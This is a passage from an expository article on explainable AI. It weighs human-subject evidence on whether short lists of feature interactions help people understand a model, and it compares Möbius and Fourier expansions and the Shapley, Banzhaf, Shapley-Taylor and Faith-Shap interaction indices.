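A third suggestion is to have software search the list. A program can find the largest interaction among thousands of terms, or every term that includes a given word. This is a good use for a dense explanation, and easier than searching the network itself. But if people only want to know what would happen with "never" masked, the software can get the exact answer without the list, by masking the word and running the model. If they want to know why, the program has to give them a summary short enough to follow. The limit then applies to the summary,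 and its readers have to trust the program's selection of what to include.

### Short lists that explain nothing

A sparse explanation can be useless if its features mean nothing to the reader. "Blocks 3, 7 and 9 together add 0.8" is a single term, but most people can't interpret it until they see what those blocks of the image contain. Karolczak and Stefanowski want groups of features that correspond to concepts people already have, but acknowledge that nobody has yet extracted such groups well from tables.

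We can also make any explanation sparse by defining a new feature that equals the model's output, so that the explanation needs only one term. But understanding that feature is exactly as hard as understanding the model. Halford, Wilson and Phillips discuss a similar trick, which simplifies a relation among several things by inventing a separate symbol for each combination. They reply that whoever assigns the symbols has to process the full relation first.

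The most serious objection is that a sparse account of a dense model is false. Suppose a model has 190 pair terms of equal size, and each adds or subtracts its weight depending on whether an even or odd number of its two features is kept. If a coin toss decides whether each feature is kept, every term accounts for an equal share of the variation. A list of any ten of them then has an R² of 10/190, or about 0.05, which makes it close to worthless as an explanation. Whether trained networks resemble this model is an empirical question.

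One reply is that an explanation can leave things out without being false. Someone who says a dropped match caused a fire can be right without mentioning the oxygen. Tim Miller's review found that people routinely select one or two causes from a very large number, and that biases influence which ones they choose. But this is evidence about the explanations people give and accept, and people can be satisfied with a short explanation and still predict the model's behavior badly.

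A better reply is to report how much the list leaves out. A list with an R² of 0.9 is a partial account, and it misleads only if someone presents it as complete. But a high R² doesn't show that the list explains a particular case. If that case depends on a rule like the twenty-input alarm, the list can omit the rule and R² will barely fall.

People given the whole dense list may not use all of it. Halford warned in *How much information is too much information?* (University of Queensland, 2005) that overloaded workers may fall back on a simpler version of their task and make the wrong decision. He was talking about jobs such as coordinating firefighters, but readers of a long explanation may well do the same and read only the top few lines. They would then be relying on a sparse explanation anyway, one whose faithfulness nobody had measured.

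### Necessary, sufficient or helpful?

Sparsity isn't sufficient for understanding, because a short list can use meaningless features or leave out most of what the model does. A model also doesn't have to be sparse in a fixed kind of term to be understood. For example, suppose a model with twenty inputs returns 1 when more than half of them are present and 0 otherwise. Written as AND terms, it has a non-zero weight for every group of eleven or more inputs. That makes 431,910 terms, with weights from 1 for the groups of eleven to −92,378 for the full set. Nobody could make sense of that list, but people can understand the model from its one-sentence rule.

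Defenders of the argument can correctly answer that the sentence uses a different feature, the number of inputs present, and that the explanation is sparse again with this feature. But this changes the claim to say only that an explanation must be short in some terms the reader already understands. Almost everything people understand meets that requirement, and the requirement gives researchers no reason to stop at ten AND terms rather than fifty.

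Sparsity often helps people understand an explanation, though this depends on the reader and the task. It should help most when people have little time to work out how unfamiliar features affect one another. As a rough guide, the experiments suggest that readers can manage three features considered jointly, find four hard, and probably can't manage five unless a simple rule such as "all of these" covers them. The experiments give no comparable figure for the number of separate terms. A developer looking for faulty training data might use thousands of terms with a good search tool, while a patient who asks why a model flagged a scan probably needs only a few, each linking two or three findings that a doctor can name.

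## What do experiments with people show?

The experiments on memory and graph reading involved no model, so they can only suggest how people would cope with an explanation of one. Other researchers have tested explanations directly, measuring how quickly people could use them, how well people could predict the model's output from them, whether people noticed the model's mistakes, or which explanation people preferred. These measures can give different results, and people who can predict a model well may still fail to notice when it is wrong.

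### Longer lists of rules

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) gave people lists of if-then rules that supposedly came from a machine-learning system. The rules described the tastes or medical treatment of aliens, so that nobody could rely on what they already knew. One rule might be that an alien is sad on a rainy weekend, and another that a sad alien wants vegetables and candy, or spices. Participants read about the alien's situation and a recommended meal or medicine, and judged whether the recommendation followed from the rules.

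The researchers recruited 600 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analysed the 452 who passed practice questions. Each person took part in one of six experiments. Each experiment used either the food version or the medical version, and varied the length of the list, the number of new concepts (such as "sad"), or how often the same condition appeared.

Most of the same team extended the work a year later. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, recruited 900 people and analysed 367. They added two tasks: working out a recommendation from the rules, and saying whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether a recommendation was right. Both studies estimated how many seconds each kind of change added to a correct answer:

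| Change to the explanation | 2018, food | 2018, medical | 2019, food | 2019, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more item in each rule's conclusion | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Defining concepts by name instead of spelling them out | 15.3 | 11.8 | 7.9 | 13.0 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

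Some of these estimates are uncertain. In the 2019 study, repetition had no clear effect. The effect of extra lines was statistically significant in only one of the two versions after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

In all four columns, a new concept added more time than an extra line. The difference was large in 2019, when going from two lines to ten added eight or nine seconds and going from one concept to five added about 24. It was less clear in 2018, when going from two lines to ten added 26 to 30 seconds and going from one concept to five added 18 to 34.

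However, the comparison is slightly unfair to concepts. Readers could skip any line whose conditions didn't apply, but the researchers designed the questions so that every concept was needed for the answer. The results may therefore reflect how many parts of an explanation a reader has to use, rather than how many it contains. This matters for lists of interactions because the reader has to add up the weights of the AND terms. With "never" and "fails" both kept, a reader needs three weights to get the output, whereas someone reading the alien rules mostly has to find the ones that apply. An extra interaction may well add more time than the one to four seconds added by an extra rule.

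The researchers expected named concepts to save time, since a name is shorter than the conditions it stands for. Instead, people were faster when the conditions were spelled out wherever they applied. One likely reason is that every question was about a different alien with different rules, so people had no chance to learn the combinations as chunks and had to look up what each new name meant.

The added complexity had little effect on accuracy. In 2018, longer lists lowered it slightly, and extra concepts in the medical version raised it slightly. In 2019, no change to the explanation had a statistically reliable effect. But the researchers told people to put accuracy before speed, so people probably responded to any difficulty by taking longer. The researchers also excluded everyone who failed the practice questions, which in 2019 was more than half of those recruited. The finding therefore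 applies to people who could already do the task, with lists of up to ten lines.

The kind of question mattered much more. In the 2019 experiments on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about a changed input than to work out a recommendation, and their odds of answering correctly were less than a quarter as high. People who want to know about interactions usually ask this harder kind of question, such as how the review's score would change without "never".

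### Grouping details and leaving them out

A more recent experiment compared two ways of simplifying an explanation. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) studied programs made of logical rules rather than neural networks. Just under 100 people, recruited online, learned to classify invented flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each kind, they saw two examples with an explanation, then classified six new specimens without one.

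The full explanation for one cactus listed six attributes that all had to apply for it to grow slowly, including many arms, a short height and a thick stem. This is a single AND term of order six. One group of participants saw full explanations like this. For a second group, the researchers clustered values that led to the same result, so "water" and "mud" became "water or mud". For a third, they removed attributes that made no difference to any specimen. For a fourth, they did both.

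Clustering improved accuracy on the new specimens, both alone and combined with removal. People who saw explanations that used both also answered faster than those who saw the full explanation. Saribatur and colleagues conclude that clustering helps understanding and removal saves effort. The evidence that removal saves effort is weak, since they report no significant gain in speed or accuracy for removal alone, and only 15 people were in that group. The overall effect on accuracy was also borderline (p = 0.049).

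Across all groups, people correctly classified 82% of the specimens that met the rule and 70% of those that didn't. Many people can therefore learn a rule with several conditions from two explained examples, at least when the rule requires all the conditions to be met. None of the simplified explanations made people significantly more confident, even when they performed better.

Participants saw each cluster described by its contents, such as "water or mud", rather than by a new name. The faster readers of the alien rules also saw the conditions spelled out. Together, the two experiments suggest that grouping helps when readers can see what is in the group, though neither tested groups of interacting features.

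### Two features or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) is the largest study of how the number of features affects people. It reports four experiments, with 3,800 people in total, on a model that predicted apartment prices in New York City. The model used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the model's coefficients, which show how much each feature adds to the price, and others saw only which features the model used. The researchers chose the apartments and adjusted the models so that almost every prediction was the same in all conditions. Any difference in people's behaviour therefore had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

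In the first experiment, 998 people studied ten apartments and then guessed what the model would predict for others. Those who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients made the smallest errors, while those who saw all eight coefficients made the largest, worse even than people who saw no coefficients. The average errors of these two groups differed by $129,000, about 11% of the average price. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same ranking. The researchers hadn't planned the comparison that put the eight-coefficient group last, but the result appeared in both experiments, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

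This is good evidence that a shorter explanation can make a model easier to predict. Anyone who saw the eight coefficients could have calculated the prediction by multiplying each one by the apartment's value for that feature and adding up the results, but few people can have done so accurately. Readers may not step through an explanation even when they could, which is a problem for the argument that dense lists are fine because people can work through them one term at a time.

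But sparsity usually reduces accuracy more than it did in this experiment, where the two-feature model was nearly as accurate as the eight-feature one. Cutting an explanation of a neural network to two terms may make it much less faithful, and people would then be good at predicting the explanation's output but not the network's. Both models were also purely additive, so the experiment doesn't show whether eight interactions are harder to use than eight single features.

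Being better able to predict the model's estimates did not lead people to use the model better. For typical apartments, the model's estimates were more accurate than people's own, so following it more closely would have helped them. But those who saw the two coefficients followed it no more closely than those who saw only that it used eight features. In the first experiment, they reported slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference disappeared in the second experiment.

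### Catching the model's mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also included apartments that the model badly overpriced. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the size of the apartment, and valued this one at $1.5 million. It was wrong because it lacked an interaction between bathrooms and size, so it couldn't account for a third bathroom being worth much less in a tiny apartment than in a large one.

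The researchers had expected people who saw the coefficients to catch this more easily, because the large sum for each bathroom was on the screen. But in the first two experiments, people who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't. Even those with the two-feature version gave an average estimate of $1.48 million.

The effect was absent in the third experiment, where people had estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. The fourth experiment used only the two-feature model and showed half of the participants a red message pointing out the unusual mix of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the coefficients again did worse than those who didn't. With the message, the two groups did not differ significantly, and both corrected the price further.

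Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra detail distracted people from the apartment itself. The effect of the message fits this explanation, but two coefficients are not much detail. People may instead have found the price more convincing once they could see how the model calculated it. The experiments can't separate these possibilities, because the researchers didn't record how people reached their answers. An accurate and very short explanation made people worse at catching a large error, and a short warning about the input fixed the problem.

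An explanation that includes interactions might do better here, because a reader could check for an interaction between bathrooms and floor area. However, a list of a model's strongest interactions doesn't show the ones the model should have had, so the reader would need to know enough about apartments to notice that this one is missing.

### When the shorter explanation does worse

In *COGAM* (2020), Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues compared three explanations of house prices in Boston. The simplest was a sparse linear model, which leaves out the least useful features and multiplies each of the others by a fixed number. They drew it as a single bar chart. The most detailed was a generalized additive model, which gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. The third was a hybrid that used curves for some features, multipliers for others, and left out the rest. They picked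 a hybrid that was about as accurate as the full set of curves but, by their estimate, about as easy to read as the bar chart.

Participants studied one of the three explanations for as long as they liked, then tried to reproduce parts of it from memory. They read the hybrid about as fast as the sparse model and remembered it about as well. The full set of curves took longer to read and was harder to remember. The researchers then showed the explanation again and asked how much the price would change if a feature went from one value to another. On this task, people with all the curves made the smallest errors, followed by people with the hybrid and then people with the sparse model.

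The reason is probably the arithmetic. A reader using a curve can look up two heights and subtract, while a reader using a multiplier has to multiply, and some participants had trouble with negative multipliers. One complained that the multipliers "relied on me doing a large portion of the math". The experiment shows that the explanation that is quickest to read and easiest to remember can be the worst one to use, though it doesn't prove that more terms help. For lists of interactions, this suggests giving the output for each combination of features alongside the weights. A reader of the "never fails" example could then look up +0.5 in a table instead of adding −0.4, −0.6 and +1.5.

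Only 398 of the 1,858 people who attempted the main study passed its chart-reading test. The study's findings therefore apply to people who read charts well, and most of the public might struggle with all three explanations.

Lage and colleagues also summarise older evidence against brevity. Allahyari and Lavesson reported in 2011 that people sometimes found larger models easier to understand. In 2013, Kulesza and colleagues varied how accurate an explanation was and how much of a recommendation system's reasoning it covered. They found that completeness was important for helping people form an accurate picture of the system. This is the most direct challenge to short lists, which are incomplete by design. But the study was qualitative, covered one kind of system, and doesn't show how many terms are enough.

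Longer explanations can also make people too trusting. Lage and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Bussone and colleagues of software that helps doctors make decisions. Overly detailed explanations increased trust but led people to rely on the software too much. With short explanations or none, people didn't over-rely on the software but trusted it less. People may therefore prefer longer explanations because these seem thorough, rather than because they improve understanding.

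### Effort and preference

Asking people about every explanation is slow, so some researchers have looked for a formula that predicts how demanding an explanation will be. Abdul and colleagues counted the stretches between a curve's turning points, on the theory that people take in each stretch as a unit. In a preliminary study with 305 people, a formula explained about a third of the variation in the logarithm of reading time. It used the numbers of graphs, stretches and bars, along with the reader's age and recall.

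Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, did better with ratings of effort. They showed 57 people a selection from 144 curves and asked them to rate the mental effort of each from 1 to 9. The best predictor was the number of kinks, meaning the peaks and troughs of the curve:

effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + number of kinks).

This formula explained 86.4% of the variation in the average ratings. The count of stretches explained almost as much, 85.7%. Under the formula, going from one kink to two adds about 0.56 to the rating, while going from eleven to twelve adds only 0.11. If effort jumped at a fixed limit, such as four or seven items, we would not expect the ratings to rise this smoothly. But the number of kinks in one curve is not the number of terms in a list, and the effort people report is not the same as how much they understand.

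The 86.4% figure also overstates how well the formula predicts any one person, because it applies to averages over at least 12 people. When participants chose the more demanding of two curves, their choices matched the formula's prediction in 75% of cases and contradicted it in 16%. In the other 9%, the curves had the same number of kinks. Kruschel and colleagues removed all context from the plots and didn't test interactions.

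What the features mean to people also matters. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) kept each explanation at five features and changed only which five. They used two datasets, one about telephone customers and one about the physical signs of smoking. One version of each model used the five most informative features. The other started from eight or nine informative features and used the five that people had rated easiest to understand. In the smoking data, this replaced two blood measurements with age and weight. The models' accuracy hardly changed.

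Rossberg and colleagues then turned the SHAP values into short paragraphs, recruited 126 people to judge them, and analysed the responses of 119. Half scored the explanations separately on a scale from 10 to 50. Explanations with the more understandable features scored only 1.03 points higher for the telephone data and 0.08 points higher for the smoking data, and neither difference was significant. The other half saw the two versions side by side and picked the one they understood better. The estimated chance of picking the version with the more understandable features was 64.5% for the telephone data and about 71.5% for the smoking data.

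People can evidently prefer one explanation to another without rating it much higher on its own. A researcher would therefore report a clear success from the side-by-side comparison alone but no effect from the ratings alone. Rossberg and colleagues didn't test comprehension, so neither measure shows whether anybody understood the model better. The preference does support the view that a short list of features is of little use if readers don't know what those features are.

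### Reading displays of interactions

None of these experiments gave people a list of weighted interactions among three or more features and asked them to predict what a model would do. The alien rules combine conditions with "and" and "or", but have no weights. Halford's participants and Du and Sun's students read bar graphs that contained interactions of order three and four, but only one or two at a time, and the graphs didn't describe a model. The claim that people can use a sparse list of higher-order interactions therefore rests on indirect evidence.

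The most direct evidence on how people read a model's interactions concerns pairs of features, and it isn't encouraging. In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 people with no technical background for about an hour each. The participants saw cards with twelve forms of explanation for tasks such as estimating a house price or a person's risk of diabetes. One card showed an interaction between two features as a heatmap, with one feature on each axis and colour showing the prediction. Jin and colleagues report that only a few participants could read it correctly, but don't give a number. One participant called it "less accessible to understand".

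Participants may have struggled with the heatmap rather than with interactions. Reading a heatmap of age and body weight means comparing many shades of colour, whereas an interaction between two words that are either kept or masked can be shown with only four numbers. Participants' only training with the cards was also a short introduction. Du and Sun's students, who had practised, did much better with bars.

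By contrast, all 32 participants understood the charts that gave each feature one score, and they chose them often. But some then assumed that the features worked independently, which the charts didn't show. One participant, shown a high score for blood sugar and a lower one for calories, said they would rather just focus on blood sugar, as if the two were unrelated.

Even people who try to consider combinations of features can mistake two separate effects for an interaction. Another participant objected to a chart of price against house size, because a small new house might sell for more than a large old one. Jin and colleagues count this as a complaint about missing interactions, but a model that added one amount for size and another for age could give the same result without any interaction.

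Several participants wanted to choose which pairs of features to look at. One also wanted the system to show only the pairs that mattered, which would be a sparse explanation. Jin and colleagues recommend a design like this, but they used mock-up cards rather than the output of a working model, so they couldn't test whether people would understand the selected pairs any better.

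## How should an interaction be measured?

Designers must decide how to measure an interaction before their system can show people only the ones that matter. In a longer input, the interaction of 1.5 between "never" and "fails" can change depending on which other words the mask keeps. Researchers handle this either with a transform, which rewrites the full set of outputs as an equally long set of weights without losing information, or with an interaction index, which gives each group of features one summary score. Two indices can assign scores of opposite sign to the same pair.

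### AND terms and parity terms

The Möbius transform is the formula given earlier for the weights of AND terms, and its inverse turns the weights back into outputs:

m(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) v(S), summed over every set S inside T,

v(S) = Σ m(T), summed over every group T inside S.

The Möbius coefficient m(T) is the part of the output that appears only once all the features in T are present, with every other feature masked. Möbius coefficients therefore describe a model from the bottom up, starting with an empty input and adding features.

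The Fourier transform uses parity terms instead. The parity term for a group T equals +1 when a mask keeps an even number of T's features and −1 when it keeps an odd number. With |S ∩ T| for the number of T's features that the mask keeps, the transform and its inverse are

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| v(S), summed over all 2ⁿ masks,

v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| F(T), summed over all 2ⁿ groups.

For the empty group, F is the average output over all masks. For any other group, F is half the difference between the average output over masks that keep an even number of the group's features and the average over masks that keep an odd number. In the toy pair, the output averages 0.25 over masks that keep both words or neither, and −0.5 over masks that keep only one, so the pair's coefficient is 0.375.

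| Group | AND weight, m(T) | Parity weight, F(T) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −0.125 |
| "never" | −0.4 | −0.175 |
| "fails" | −0.6 | −0.075 |
| both | +1.5 | +0.375 |

Both columns reproduce all four outputs. If we keep only "never", the parity terms for "never" and for the pair change sign, and the sum is −0.125 + 0.175 − 0.075 − 0.375 = −0.4. The signs are easy to misread because a negative parity weight for a single word means keeping that word raises the output on average.

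### Sparse in one form, dense in another

Suppose a document states the same fact in two places, and a chatbot answers correctly if it sees at least one of them. Writing this OR as a sum of AND terms takes a weight of +1 for each passage and −1 for the pair, to avoid counting the fact twice. An OR of k features needs a term for every non-empty group of features, with a weight of +1 for odd-sized groups and −1 for even-sized ones, so ten features need 1,023 terms.

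Parity is even harder to express with AND terms. A model that returns 1 when an odd number of its ten features are present, and 0 otherwise, also needs 1,023 AND terms, with weights from 1 for single features to −512 for the full group, even though its output is always 0 or 1. Conversely, one AND term on k features becomes 2ᵏ parity terms, each of size 1/2ᵏ.

| Function of k features | AND terms | OR terms | Parity terms |
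|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 2ᵏ − 1 | 2ᵏ |
| OR | 2ᵏ − 1 | 1 | 2ᵏ |
| 1 if an odd number are present | 2ᵏ − 1 | 2ᵏ − 1 | 2 (one is the constant) |

Many rules require some features to be present and others to be absent. A decision tree, for instance, reaches each of its final branches through a series of such conditions. Thies and colleagues prove a formula for these branches, which shows that a rule requiring r features to be kept and l features to be masked has 2ˡ AND terms, so only the absent features increase the number of terms.

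Anyone who claims that a model is sparse therefore has to say which kind of term they are counting. Some researchers fit AND and OR terms together so that neither kind of rule looks complicated. The highest order in a model, meaning the largest number of features in any term, is the same in all three forms. A low maximum order also limits how much the number of terms can differ between forms. An AND term with three features becomes at most eight parity terms, so a short list stays fairly short, but an AND term with ten features can become up to 1,024.

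Counting terms can exaggerate the difference, though, because many may be tiny. The 1,024 parity terms of a ten-feature AND are each smaller than a thousandth. Dropping them all barely changes the average error, but the explanation is then wrong in the one case where the AND is true, as with the twenty-input alarm.

### What it costs to leave terms out

With parity terms, the cost of leaving some out is easy to calculate. The explanation's error on a mask is the sum of the dropped terms. Squaring that sum gives the square of each dropped term, plus products of different terms. A parity term is always +1 or −1, so its square is 1 and it contributes F(T)². The product of two different parity terms is itself a parity term, for the features that belong to exactly one of the two groups. It equals +1 for half of all masks and −1 for the other half, so it averages to zero. All the products disappear,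 and the mean squared error is

Σ F(T)², summed over the dropped groups.

Mathematicians call such a set of terms orthonormal. The same argument shows that the variance of the outputs is the sum of the squares of all the coefficients except the constant. For the toy pair, the variance is 0.0306 + 0.0056 + 0.1406 = 0.1769. The two single-word terms account for 0.0363 of it, so the best explanation with one score per word has an R² of about 0.20. An explanation with just the constant and the pair term has an R² of about 0.80.

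The best ten parity terms, besides the constant, are therefore the ten largest, and their weights stay the same whichever others are included. This isn't true of AND terms because they overlap. Whenever the pair term is on, both single-word terms are on too. If we keep the pair's AND weight of 1.5 and drop the single-word terms, the explanation predicts 1.5 for the full phrase instead of 0.5, and R² falls to −1.15. Refitting the weight and adding a constant raises R² to 0.74.

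In *Learning to Understand*, Kang and colleagues refit their AND weights by regression for this reason. Even with about twenty features, where they could run every mask, they had no efficient way to find the best list of a given length, so they took the lowest orders first. They found that a few thousand AND terms are enough, but a better choice of terms might need fewer.

The simple rule for parity terms holds only when every mask counts equally, as if a coin toss decided whether to keep each feature. If the masks keep 93% of the features, parity terms also overlap, and their squares no longer add up to the error.

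### Why noise grows in the Möbius basis

An error in a single output can change the Möbius coefficients much more than the Fourier coefficients. If v(none) is too high by 0.1, all 2ⁿ Möbius coefficients are off by 0.1, some too high and others too low, while each Fourier coefficient is off by only 0.1/2ⁿ.

Suppose every output has an independent random error with standard deviation σ. The error in m(T) then has a standard deviation of 2^(|T|/2) σ, because m(T) adds and subtracts 2^|T| outputs. That is 2σ for a pair and 32σ for a group of ten. F(T) averages all 2ⁿ outputs, so its error has a standard deviation of σ/2^(n/2) for a group of any size, or about σ/1,000 with twenty features.

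Part of this gap exists only because parity weights are on a smaller scale. Multiplying a pair's parity weight by four puts it on the same scale as its AND weight, and turns 0.375 into 1.5 in the toy example. With twenty features, the rescaled weight has an error of about 0.004σ, still 512 times smaller than the AND weight's 2σ. This is because the parity weight averages the interaction over all 262,144 selections of the other features, while the AND weight uses only the selection in which they are all masked. The toy pair has no other features, so the two errors are equal after rescaling.

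With a neural network, the noise is mostly the many small terms that a short list leaves out. The Möbius algorithm in *Learning to Understand* coped with simulated noise, but Kang and colleagues report in *SPEX* that it failed in practice because the Möbius basis amplified the noise, and they switched to the Fourier transform. Readers who prefer AND terms can still have them, since

m(T) = (−2)^|T| Σ F(U), summed over every group U that contains T.

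But the factor in front multiplies any errors in the Fourier coefficients by 4 for a pair and by 1,024 for a group of ten.

### Four interaction indices

Few people want all 2ⁿ coefficients. An interaction index gives scores only to groups of up to a few features, and each score takes the rest of the input into account. It starts from the joint effect of a group T when the mask also keeps a set S of other features:

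Δ(T, S) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |L|) v(S and L), summed over every set L inside T.

For a pair, this is the four-measurement formula with S kept throughout. If S is empty, it equals m(T). For example, suppose a model returns 1 when at least two of its three features are present, and 0 otherwise. With the third feature masked, the joint effect of the other two is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, because the model needs both to return 1. With the third feature kept, their joint effect is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because either one is then enough.

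The Banzhaf interaction index averages Δ over all sets S with equal weight. It equals (−2)^|T| F(T), so it contains the same information as the Fourier coefficients. The Shapley interaction index instead gives equal weight to every size of S. It treats the group as a single feature, adds the features in random order, and averages the joint effect at the point where the group is added.

The Shapley-Taylor index, from Dhamdhere and colleagues, requires the user to choose a maximum order d. For a group of fewer than d features, the index is the group's Möbius coefficient. For a group of exactly d features, it is the group's joint effect when added to the features that come before all its members in a random ordering of all the features.

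All three are easy to calculate from the Möbius coefficients, because each assigns a share of m(U) to the groups T inside U. In the table, s, t and u are the sizes of S, T and U, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

| Index | Weight of Δ(T, S) | Share of m(U) that T receives |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf interaction | 1 / 2^(n − t) | 1 / 2^(u − t) |
| Shapley interaction | s! (n − s − t)! / (n − t + 1)! | 1 / (u − t + 1) |
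| Shapley-Taylor, when t = d | d / (n · C(n − 1, s)) | 1 / C(u, d) |

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, start from a regression instead. They look for the weights on AND terms of order up to d that best reproduce the outputs. The fit must be exact for the empty and the full input, and any other mask that keeps s features counts with weight (n − 1) / (C(n, s) · s · (n − s)). With d = 1, this regression gives the ordinary Shapley values. For higher limits, the score is

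m(T) + (−1)^(d − t) · t/(d + t) · C(d, t) · Σ [ C(u − 1, d) / C(u + d − 1, d + t) ] m(U),

where the sum runs over groups U that contain T and have more than d features. If every mask counts equally and no output has to match exactly, the regression gives the Faith-Banzhaf index, which is the Fourier expansion cut off at order d and rewritten in AND terms.

Calculating any of these indices from its definition takes all 2ⁿ outputs, but calculating it from a short list of Möbius coefficients takes only one pass through the list. Hasegawa and Okada (2025) prove in *Interaction Tensor SHAP* that the Shapley-Taylor index is fast to compute in parallel if the value function is given as a tensor train, a compact, chain-like form. For general tensor networks, the problem is #P-hard, so probably no fast method exists. The difficulty therefore comes from how the value function is represented, and changing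 the index won't remove it.

### What separates the indices

All four indices keep three of the Shapley value's four conditions, but one of those three is extended so that a group scores zero if it contains any feature that never changes the output. The fourth condition, efficiency, requires the scores to add up to the total change in output. For single features, only the Shapley value meets all four conditions, but Tsai and colleagues point out that many indices for groups do, so choosing between them requires another criterion.

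Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, added a recursive rule. A pair's score must equal the first feature's value when the second is always present, minus its value when the second is always absent. Starting from Shapley values, this rule gives the Shapley interaction index, which gives up efficiency. In the toy pair, the individual features score 0.35 and 0.15 and their interaction scores 1.5. These add up to 2.0, although the output changes by only 0.5. Starting from Banzhaf values, which average a feature's effect over all masks equally, the same rule gives the Banzhaf interaction index. Banzhaf values don't have to add up to the total either, but if two features are merged into one, the merged feature's value is the sum of theirs.

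Dhamdhere and colleagues kept efficiency and added a rule that the weight of any AND term larger than the limit, d, must all go to groups of exactly d features. They acknowledge that the scores at the limit then mix real interactions of that order with leftovers from higher orders. Faith-Shap also keeps efficiency, but uses the regression instead of an extra rule.

Different indices can give very different scores. Consider an alarm that sounds only when all ten of its inputs are present, with scores assigned to single inputs and pairs. Each of the 45 pairs gets 1/256 from the Banzhaf index, 1/45 from Shapley-Taylor and 1/9 from the Shapley interaction index, whose pair scores add up to five times the alarm's maximum output. Faith-Shap gives each pair about 0.055 and each single input about −0.145. The Faith-Shap scores correctly add up to 1, but a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that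 each input makes the alarm less likely.

For the model that needs two of its three features, the same limit gives these scores:

| Measure | Each single feature | Each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficients | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 |
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | 1/3 | 0 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/2 | 0 |

The Shapley interaction index gives zeros here because it averages +1 and −1. Dhamdhere and colleagues find these zeros unreasonable for a model defined by interaction, but the index is correct, and its zeros show that an average can hide a strong interaction. The Faith-Shap scores also describe the outputs better than the Shapley-Taylor scores, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.33.

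Tsai and colleagues argue the other way, using the example of a team of eleven people. One person alone produces nothing, and any larger team produces one unit per member minus 0.1 for every pair of members. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the 1 and −0.1 in the rule. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0 and each pair +0.1, as if people worked better together, and the Shapley interaction index gives each pair 0. When the loss per pair is 0.2, the full team produces nothing and every Shapley-Taylor score is zero. The example is fair if the question is about large teams. But if the question is what one person can do alone, the answer should be zero, which is the score Shapley-Taylor gives. Each paper's example therefore favors its own index.

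### Which measure for which question?

For pairs, these measures differ mainly in how much of the rest of the input is present when the joint effect is measured. Suppose a mask keeps each remaining feature with probability p. In the two-of-three model, the average joint effect of a pair is 1 − 2p, which falls from +1 at p = 0 to −1 at p = 1. The Möbius coefficient uses p = 0 and the Banzhaf index uses p = ½. The Shapley interaction index averages over all values of p equally. Shapley-Taylor with a limit of two gives more weight to small values, using 2(1 − p), and Faith-Shap gives more weight to middle values, using 6p(1 − p).

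None of these indices concentrates on p = 1, where the rest of the input is intact. Yet people often want to know how features interact in that case, for example whether two words in a real prompt reinforce each other or make each other redundant. Measuring this for one pair requires no index, only four runs of the model: on the full prompt, on the prompt without each word separately, and on the prompt without both.

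Möbius coefficients are suited to recovering an exact rule or seeing what a few features do on their own. They are a poor choice when the outputs are noisy or the groups are large. Fourier coefficients are best for finding a short list of terms that predicts the model's outputs on randomly masked inputs. The Banzhaf index, which can be computed from them, shows whether two features tend to reinforce or replace each other. For a thousand-word text, though, nearly all the masks it averages over keep between 450 and 550 words, so it describes how the model responds to text with about half its words missing.

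Dividing a prediction among groups requires efficiency, which leaves Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap. Faith-Shap seems the better choice if readers will use the scores to predict other outputs. Shapley-Taylor is easier to interpret for groups below the size limit, where a score measures what the group does by itself.

Two correct methods can therefore list different interactions for the same model and input because they measure different things. A single method's list can also change when the user changes the maximum order. For the two-of-three model, raising the maximum order from two to three changes Faith-Shap's score for each pair from 0 to 1 and gives the three features together a score of −2.

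Methods that score single features often give conflicting explanations. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

Whether an index meets a condition can also depend on the value function. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) gives the example of the Shapley-Taylor index, which gives a score of zero to features the model ignores if masked values are drawn independently of the kept features, but not if they are drawn to be consistent with those features. Suppose a model uses a person's weight and ignores their height. If masked weights are drawn from people of the same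 height, then keeping only height changes the output, but adding height once weight is known does not. The four-measurement formula therefore gives a nonzero interaction between the two.

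## Do trained networks really depend on only a few interactions?

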